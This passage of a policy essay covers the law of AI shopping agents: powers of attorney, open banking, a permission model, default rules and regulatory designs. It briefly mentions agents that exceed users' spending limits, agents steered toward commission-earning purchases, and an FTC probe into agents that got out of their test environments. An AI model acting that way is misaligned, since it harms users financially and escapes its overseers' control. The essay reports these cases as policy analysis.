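| How does the user withdraw? | She revokes it, but people who don't know can still rely on it | She turns the setting off | She tells the outside company, and many banks also let her cut off access |
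| Who bears the loss from misuse? | The user, unless she can recover it from the person she appointed | The user bears any harm, and the state can fine the business | The bank refunds unauthorised payments first, then claims against the outside company if it was responsible |
| What went wrong? | Banks refused valid documents, and some relatives stole | Businesses ignored the signal, and few browsers offered it | Bank interfaces worked badly, and customers lost access at renewal |

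### Could a power of attorney name an AI agent?

The uniform Act, like the Restatement, allows companies but not software to be agents, so a user could appoint the company that provides her AI agent. She might do this unintentionally, because any signed electronic record that grants authority can be a power of attorney, whatever its title. The company would then have to follow her reasonable expectations as far as it knew them, act in good faith and stay within its authority, and no clause in the document could remove those duties.

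This argument would help the coat buyer against her provider, but it probably fails under most providers' terms. The official comment requires that the record appear to be a power of attorney, and a company that wants to avoid these duties will write its terms so that they don't look like one. The argument wouldn't help the shop, because the shop's special protection depends on a notary. Using a notary for every coat purchase would be impractical, even in Utah, where, according to the National Law Review, people have been able to sign and notarise powers of attorney electronically since May 2026. A legislature could instead give a signed mandate the same effect as a notary's stamp, so that a shop could presume the mandate was genuine.

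Copying the rest of the Act would be riskier. Its 13 subjects can be very broad because a human delegate fills in what the form leaves out. A nephew with authority over his aunt's "tangible personal property" knows that she doesn't want him to pawn her coats and what might happen to him if he did. An AI agent may misread even a much narrower instruction, so its user needs narrower terms.

The commissioners also wrote the Act's loyalty rule with families in mind, thinking of relatives who own property jointly with the principal or expect to inherit from her. Under that rule, an agent who acts carefully in the principal's best interest isn't liable merely because the agent also benefits. This would be too lenient for a company that earns commission on the coats it recommends.

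### Could a spending limit work like a privacy signal?

Global Privacy Control works partly because its signal is a single refusal that means the same thing on every site. A spending limit such as "Don't accept more than $200 from this agent" is also a refusal, and a shop could obey it by comparing the order total with the limit. A legislature could require shops to reject orders above a limit they had received, without requiring them to admit agents at all.

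The history of Do Not Track suggests that a user's setting could fail if its meaning isn't settled. With a $200 spending limit, somebody would have to decide whether the limit includes tax and delivery, and whether it applies to one order or a whole day's shopping. Standard delegation terms, like those in Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act, could settle such details in advance.

The buyer's instruction about her address works poorly as a signal to the shop, because the agent might already have revealed the address by the time the shop could obey. "Find me something warm that I'd like" is even harder to turn into a signal, because no shop could check whether the agent had followed it.

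### What open banking offers an agent's user

Most open banking permissions only let a company read data. If a budgeting app puts a restaurant bill under "groceries", the customer gets a wrong chart, but an agent that misreads a request can buy her a $260 coat she didn't want. The European purpose limit is also easier to apply to a budgeting app, which does roughly the same thing every day, than to an agent, whose purpose can change with each message from its user.

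The rules about the outside company would transfer to AI agents better than the rules about purpose. Registration, insurance and a bank that refunds first would all protect the coat buyer however her agent had interpreted her words, although the definition of "unauthorised" would have to include overspending. A limit held by her bank, as in the British payments, would go further and stop the $260 payment, but it wouldn't stop a $190 payment for a coat in the wrong size.

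Software could handle the withdrawal of permission better than paper does, because a shop can check a digital permission online before it accepts an order. The law would still need a rule for which permission counts when a user has given more than one. Under the uniform Act, a new power of attorney doesn't cancel an old one unless the new document says so, because a principal may want two people to act for her at once. But if a user tells her AI agent on Monday that it may spend up to $200, and on Tuesday that it may spend up to $150, she almost certainly means the second limit to replace the first.

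## Which limit should prevail when user, platform and statute disagree?

When a user gives her agent two different limits, the later one can replace the earlier. Timing doesn't settle a conflict between her instruction and somebody else's rule. The coat buyer can't change a shop's terms or the AI Act by typing a new message, and the shop can't raise her $200 limit.

When the user, the platform and the statute disagree about what an agent may do, the strictest rule prevails. Who pays when the agent breaks a rule is a separate and harder question.

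### A model of permission

Take everything that the coat buyer's agent could technically do. Five sets of actions matter:

- *U*: actions that her user grant allows
- *P*: actions that the agent provider's policy allows
- *D*: actions that the destination platform's terms allow
- *S*: actions that a statute makes the platform accept, whatever its terms say
- *L*: actions that the law allows

The agent may take an action only if it belongs to

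*U* ∩ *P* ∩ (*D* ∪ *S*) ∩ *L*,

where ∩ means "in both sets" and ∪ means "in at least one of them". For shopping agents in the United States, *S* is nearly empty, because no general law makes a shop accept an agent's order.

The table applies this to five things the agent might do, assuming a provider whose policy permits all of them.

| What the agent does | User | Shop or marketplace | Law | Permitted? | If it happens anyway |
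|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders a $180 coat without asking | Allows | Allows | Allows | Yes | She owes $180 |
| Orders a $260 coat without asking | Forbids | Allows | Allows | No | She probably owes $260, unless the shop saw her limit |
| Orders a $180 coat from a shop that bans agents | Allows | Forbids | Allows | No | The shop can cancel the order or hold her to it |
| Gives a seller her address before ordering | Forbids | Allows | Allows | No | The seller has the address and has probably done nothing wrong |
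| Poses as a human to a seller in France, at her request | Allows | Allows | Forbids | No | The sale may stand, and the provider may face a fine |

Each rule-maker has a veto, so adding another can only shrink what the agent may do. Meta's policy of asking for approval at every checkout would rule out even the $180 order in the top row. To give users more freedom, a legislature has to take away someone else's veto. The AI AGENT Act would do this to the largest platforms by adding actions to *S*.

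The formula doesn't produce the last column. It shows that the agent shouldn't have ordered the $260 coat, but the buyer may have to pay for it all the same. If the coat is worth only $200 to her and she can't return it, somebody has lost $60. Write *b*, *s*, *k* and *p* for the shares that fall on the buyer, the shop, the bank and the provider. Then

*b* + *s* + *k* + *p* = $60.

Once the agent has placed the order, a law that forbids it doesn't change this total. The law can only move the loss among the four parties, or give one of them a reason to prevent the next loss. A common principle in the economics of law, which Guido Calabresi developed in 1970, is to put a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That would be the provider if its software ignored a clear limit, the shop if it received the limit and charged more, and the buyer if she typed $2,000 when she meant $200.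 American law often starts by making the buyer pay, even when the software was at fault, and leaves her to sue the provider for $60.

### What the user knows best

The main argument for letting users decide is that they know what they want. Mufarrige, who directs consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, said in 2025 that individuals and families, not government, understand which products suit them best. In *Prepared Remarks for "Advertising Day on the Hill"* (2026), Mufarrige added that the agency doesn't try to second-guess consumers' preferences.

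Users also differ too much for one spending limit to suit them all, and a wrong limit does harm whether it is too high or too low. A public limit of $200 for unapproved purchases would be too high for a student with $60 to spend and too low for someone replacing a $900 parka. Some users would be furious about an extra $60, while others would happily pay it to avoid a message during a meeting.

Freedom of contract is the principle that people may make their own bargains and expect courts to enforce them. It supports the coat buyer's limit much more strongly against her provider, which accepted the limit, than against the shop, which never agreed to it and whose own terms are also a contract.

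This argument is most convincing for spending, where the user pays for her own mistakes. One weakness is that people can know what they want without being able to write it down. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote their own rules blocked fewer excessive actions than people who decided each time. But that is a stronger reason to give users better ways to express their limits than to replace those limits with a legislature's.

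### When to overrule the user

*Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), by Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner, sets out the standard theory of when the law should let people choose. They accept mandatory rules to protect people outside a contract and people inside it who can't protect themselves. Lawyers usually divide these two purposes into four reasons.

The simplest case is harm to others. A user can accept the risk that her agent will buy her a bad coat, but she can't accept risks on the seller's behalf. Similarly, California requires everyone on a confidential call to consent to its being recorded, so the user's consent alone doesn't allow her agent to record one.

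Consent can also be defective. If a user approves her fortieth prompt of the day without reading it, her click is poor evidence of what she wants. Mandatory rules can protect her from some of the consequences. Regulation E, for example, stops a bank from using a contract to increase a customer's liability. Better disclosure would also help, but only if she has the time and attention to read it.

Unequal bargaining power doesn't by itself explain bad clauses, though people also point to it because no shopper negotiates with OpenAI or Meta over their terms. A powerful company can often make more money by offering good terms at a high price than by offering bad terms. Bad clauses are more likely where customers don't notice them or where the product is free and there is no price to raise, and both conditions are common with AI agents.

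Bargaining power also matters when a contract has gaps. As Ben-Shahar explains in *Bargaining Power Theory Of Default Rules*, what the parties wanted is hypothetical if they never addressed a point, and the economic approach assumes they would have wanted the most efficient term. But a court that asked what a provider and a shopper would really have agreed to might well arrive at the provider's standard terms. A default rule meant to protect the shopper therefore needs some other justification.

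The last reason is that some actions do harm only when many users take them. The coat buyer lets her agent message 20 sellers to ask for a discount, which seems harmless. If one million users do the same, their agents send 20 million messages, or an average of 400 to each of 50,000 sellers. At two minutes per reply, a seller would need more than 13 hours to answer 400 messages.

One user's 20 messages take up 40 minutes of sellers' time, which costs them $10 at $15 an hour. If she saves $8 on her coat, she gains and will do it again, although sellers lose the $8 as well as the $10 of time. Sending none wouldn't noticeably help them either, because 19,999,980 messages would still arrive. If every agent could contact only five sellers, the total would fall to 5 million messages and each seller would spend just over three hours on them.

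These numbers are invented, and sellers could bring the cost close to zero by letting their own agents reply. A marketplace can also solve the problem without a statute, because it sees all the messages on its site and can limit them. Nobody owns email or the telephone network in the same way. The FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) reports over 2.6 million complaints to the agency about unwanted calls in its 2025 financial year, including about 1.1 million about robocalls. That is still a lot, even though complaints about unwanted calls have fallen by more than half since 2021.

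A statute can address aggregate harm without setting a number itself. The BOTS Act of 2016 prohibits getting around a ticket seller's security measures or purchasing rules. The seller chooses the limit, perhaps four tickets per customer, and Congress gives it legal force, so in the model the seller's rule becomes part of *L*. In August 2025 the FTC sued a broker that it says bought at least 379,776 tickets from Ticketmaster in just over a year, for nearly $57 million. At about $150 a ticket, no single purchase would have looked remarkable. A user who tells her agent to open a second account so that she can get eight tickets instead of four could be breaking the same law.

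### Choosing the rule for what she didn't say

Most gaps in a user's instructions call for a default rule that users can change, since there is no reason to impose one answer on everybody. For example, the coat buyer never said whether her $200 includes delivery. The obvious default is the one most users would choose. If 80 users in 100 want delivery included and changing the setting takes a minute, the group will spend 20 minutes changing it when the default includes delivery and 80 minutes when it doesn't.

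Ayres and Gertner are better known for a less obvious idea, the penalty default. They argue that the law should sometimes choose a term that one party dislikes, to give that party a reason to speak up. The usual example is *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), in which a mill stood idle because a carrier was late with its broken crankshaft. The English court refused to make the carrier pay for the mill's lost profits, which the carrier had no reason to foresee. This rule gives a miller with a lot at stake a reason to tell the carrier, who can then take more care or charge more.

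Agency law already gives the coat buyer a reason of this kind to reveal her limit, though she may still prefer to hide it while her agent haggles. A penalty default might work better against the provider. Suppose the provider had to cover any overspending unless it had told the user, on the screen where she sets her limit, how often its agents exceed such limits, which it can measure but she can't. The provider would have to disclose the figure, pay for the mistakes or fix the software, any of which would leave her better off.

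This approach has serious critics. Eric Posner argued in 2006 that American contract law contains no real penalty defaults, and that *Hadley* has other explanations. Schwartz and Scott (2020) think the drafters of default rules lacked the local knowledge to write efficient ones. The drafters fell back on broad standards meant to work in any context, whereas parties who put standards in their own contracts add specific terms that show a court what they were trying to achieve. Scott had earlier complained that one colleague's model of how parties handle risk was too complex to generalise from with any confidence.

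Schwartz and Scott were writing about businesses, which can draft their own terms. A shopper won't write a clause about delivery charges, so her provider will write it for her. That weakens the objection that the law's drafters know too little, because the provider knows more but has its own interests. Their point about standards still applies, because a shop's software could apply "$200 including delivery" without further information but could do little with "The agent shall act reasonably."

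A default also needs a rule for how users can change it. If one click is enough, tired users will click. It would make sense to let the coat buyer lower her limit with one tap but require her to type the new amount to raise it. She still decides, and typing the amount makes it a little more likely that she has thought about it.

### Should the law itself vary from user to user?

A legislature could set different defaults for different people. Ben-Shahar and Porat, in *Personalized law*, imagine replacing the shared standard of the reasonable person with a "reasonable you" standard for each person. Skilled doctors would have to take more care, and the most vulnerable consumers would get more protection. In a post on Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs, Ben-Shahar points out that the law already expects more care from drivers on a dark, rainy night but rarely considers who is driving.

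Their proposal includes default rules. Porat and Lior Strahilevitz had earlier suggested using an algorithm to predict how someone who died without a will would have wanted to leave her property (University of Chicago Law School, 2022). A similar algorithm could set a spending limit for users who haven't chosen one, perhaps starting the student at $60 and the parka owner at $900.

Unlike a user grant, which records what the user said, a personalised default records what somebody's software predicts she would have said. That is fairly harmless if she can see the figure and change it. Personalised defaults are harder to defend for rules that protect other people. A seller who receives 400 messages bears the same burden whether the senders are cautious or impulsive shoppers.

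In *Why Personalized Law?*, Eidenmueller (2022) rejects Ben-Shahar and Porat's claim that personalised law is a "precision tool" for whatever goal a lawmaker has. He thinks it fits most naturally with utilitarianism and related theories, which judge rules by their effect on people's wellbeing. Even the designer of a default spending limit has to choose which goal it serves. The software could predict the amount the buyer would approve at the time or the amount that would leave her better off next month, and for some shoppers these are very different.

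*The Political Economy of Personalized Law* (2024) also criticizes personalized rules, arguing that uniform rules protect minorities and make injustice easier to detect. If every card user's liability stops at $50, a customer with a bill for $90 can tell that something is wrong, and a newspaper can explain the rule in one sentence. If a formula set each user's limit somewhere between $10 and $400, she couldn't tell, and her neighbours would have less reason to join her complaint. This seems a strong argument for keeping liability rules uniform, but it has much less force against a personalized spending default that anyone can change.

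Predicting what limit a user would accept also requires personal data. Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* warns that agents are ideal for surveillance pricing, in which a company uses personal data to charge each customer the most she is likely to pay. A prediction that a shopper would accept a $200 limit is nearly a prediction that she would pay $200. A shop that obtained it might charge her more for a $150 coat.

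### Four ways to set the rules

Lawmakers could leave agents to existing law, rely on industry standards, give a few standard permissions a fixed legal meaning, or set public caps.

The FTC favours existing law for now. It told the Senate on 15 April 2026 that it was encouraging growth in AI by pursuing companies that deceive people, "rather than burdening innovation by regulation". On the same day its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, argued that the agency shouldn't become an overarching regulator of AI, according to *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* (Koenig, 2026). Ferguson repeated in September that this was not the time for new laws, according to *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* (Zweifel-Keegan). But Ferguson left open the possibility of new powers if product liability and consumer protection law prove insufficient.

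Existing law can do a fair amount to hold providers to the limits they advertise. The FTC acted against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as about 98% accurate. According to Mufarrige's *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (2026), the tool had been 53% accurate on non-academic text in the company's own tests. A provider would be in much the same position if it advertised agents that "never exceed your limit" when they had exceeded limits in its own tests.

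A proposed FTC policy statement of July 2026 could reach further. As DiResta explains in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (2026), a wrong answer from an AI system isn't necessarily deceptive, but a company may deceive users if it designs the system to pursue aims they wouldn't expect. The company can avoid this by disclosing those aims clearly, outside the fine print. The FTC was mainly worried about ideological bias, but the same reasoning would fit an agent that picks the $260 coat because the agent's provider earns a commission.

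This approach may not get the coat buyer her $60 back. Ferguson compared an AI agent to a tool that does what someone tells it to do, but her agent did something she had told it not to do. An honest provider whose agent makes an occasional mistake probably hasn't deceived her. Even if it has, the FTC can't rely on the provision it had long used to win refunds, because the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management* (2021) that the provision doesn't authorise them. The agency has other routes to a refund and has asked Congress to restore this one.

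Case-by-case law also develops slowly. Forkast reports that in July 2026 the Congressional Research Service found no federal guidance specifically on AI agents. The FTC has since opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic over, among other things, agents that got out of their test environments, but that investigation does not set a rule about a shopper's limit. Kolt doubts that ordinary enforcement will work well against systems that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions nobody can interpret.

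Industry standards can block a prohibited payment before it goes through, so no one has to enforce the limit afterwards. Google, Mastercard and Visa are working on such standards, and the Consumer Bankers Association has suggested private network rules to govern liability. Companies can also revise a technical standard much faster than Congress can amend a statute. But Visa and American Express already put the cost of the same mistake on different people, so a common data format wouldn't settle who pays. The sellers who receive agents' messages have little influence over these standards.

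A statutory form would give a few permissions a fixed meaning. "Spending limit", for example, could mean the most that an agent may commit across all orders until a stated date, including tax and delivery. A shop that received the limit could not enforce an order above it, but could rely on any order within it, even if the buyer later said she had meant something else. The form would answer the question of cost that the model leaves out. Senator Warner's bill provides for standard terms of delegation, and the uniform power of attorney takes a similar approach for paper documents.

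Mufarrige has described a test that such a form would have to pass to win the FTC's support. Mufarrige opposes economy-wide rules but accepts narrow ones that rest on strong evidence, address a clearly defined market failure and fall within authority Congress has given the agency. The market failure here is fairly clear, because a shop can't respect a limit it can't read. The evidence is thinner, because nobody has published a good count of how often agents exceed their users' limits. Congress also hasn't given the FTC specific authority to write the form.

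Fixed public caps are the bluntest of these designs, but Europe already has one that affects agents. EU rules let a bank skip strong customer authentication for online payments of up to €30, until the customer has spent €100 or made five such payments. An agent could use this exemption to make small purchases without the customer authenticating each one. Few people argue for a general cap on what agents may spend. Caps have more support where they protect others, as with the ticket limits that Congress backed.

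| Design | Autonomy | Spending | Communication | Main supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law, case by case | Weak: it punishes false claims about settings but rarely says when an agent must ask | Mixed: the rules exist, but the user often pays first | Good for calls, patchy for written messages | The FTC |
| Industry standards | Fair: companies could agree on which actions need approval, but now draw the line in different places | Good at blocking payments, poor at deciding who bears a loss | Weak: recipients have little say | Google, Mastercard, Visa and the Consumer Bankers Association |
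| Statutory form with fixed meanings | Fair: "ask before paying" is easy to define, "ask before anything risky" is not | Best: the limit is a number and its legal effect is known | Fair: it can cover when to reveal an address but not how to haggle | Senator Warner, and the uniform law commissioners for powers of attorney |
| Fixed public caps | Crude, except for a few acts such as voting | Poor: one number can't suit every user | Best for volume, because the harm falls on others | EU legislators for small payments, and Congress for tickets |

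No design is best on every measure, and a legislature could combine several. It could adopt a statutory form for spending and a cap on unsolicited messages, with industry standards for transmitting both between computers, but it would still have to rely on existing law to deal with lies.

### Three objections

Standard terms can lock in assumptions about current technology. A definition written in 2026 may be outdated by 2030, when agents may buy things in ways nobody has thought of. The limit on a single British contactless card payment, for example, rose in several steps from £10 in 2007 to £100 in 2021, and in 2026 the regulator let banks start setting their own limits. In the electronic contracting statute, UETA, the definition of software still works, but the error rule doesn't fit shopping agents.

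The practical answer is to fix the meaning of a term and leave the number and the technology open. For example, "the total the buyer pays, including tax and delivery" means the same thing whatever software places the order. A regulator could add new terms without waiting for Congress. Users could still write anything they liked outside the form, but it wouldn't have the same legal effect. Somebody will still want a permission that the form lacks, but this approach would make the problem smaller.

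The objection that caps burden capable users is correct for most spending caps. Someone who can't easily use a screen might rely on an agent to buy $1,200 of groceries and household goods a month. With a cap of $30 per unapproved purchase, she would have to approve every larger order or split her shopping into at least 40 small ones. She may understand her agent better than the legislator who wrote the rule. For purchases with her own money, the cap should therefore be a default that she can raise by a deliberate step. But a capable user has no better claim than anyone else to an exemption from a limit on messages, because her skill with the software doesn't reduce the time sellers spend dealing with them.

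Private standards may favour the large firms that write them. A big provider can send engineers to every meeting and build its product around the result, while a small coat shop learns of the standard when its checkout stops working. Ferguson has said regulators shouldn't listen only to incumbents about how to regulate them. He has also doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking exemptions from antitrust law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Those companies wanted to agree on limits to AI development, which has little to do with shopping, but the same suspicion is reasonable when large firms write private standards.

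Small firms don't necessarily do better without a standard. ACT, a trade group for small and medium-sized developers, told the FTC that its members have limited resources to interpret uncertain regulatory standards. Case-by-case law contains many such standards. A short public form that is free to use, with a free test any developer can run, would probably cost a small company less than a lawyer's opinion or a seat on a standards committee. The form would also have to work for open-source agents, or it would give people another reason to use a large company's product.
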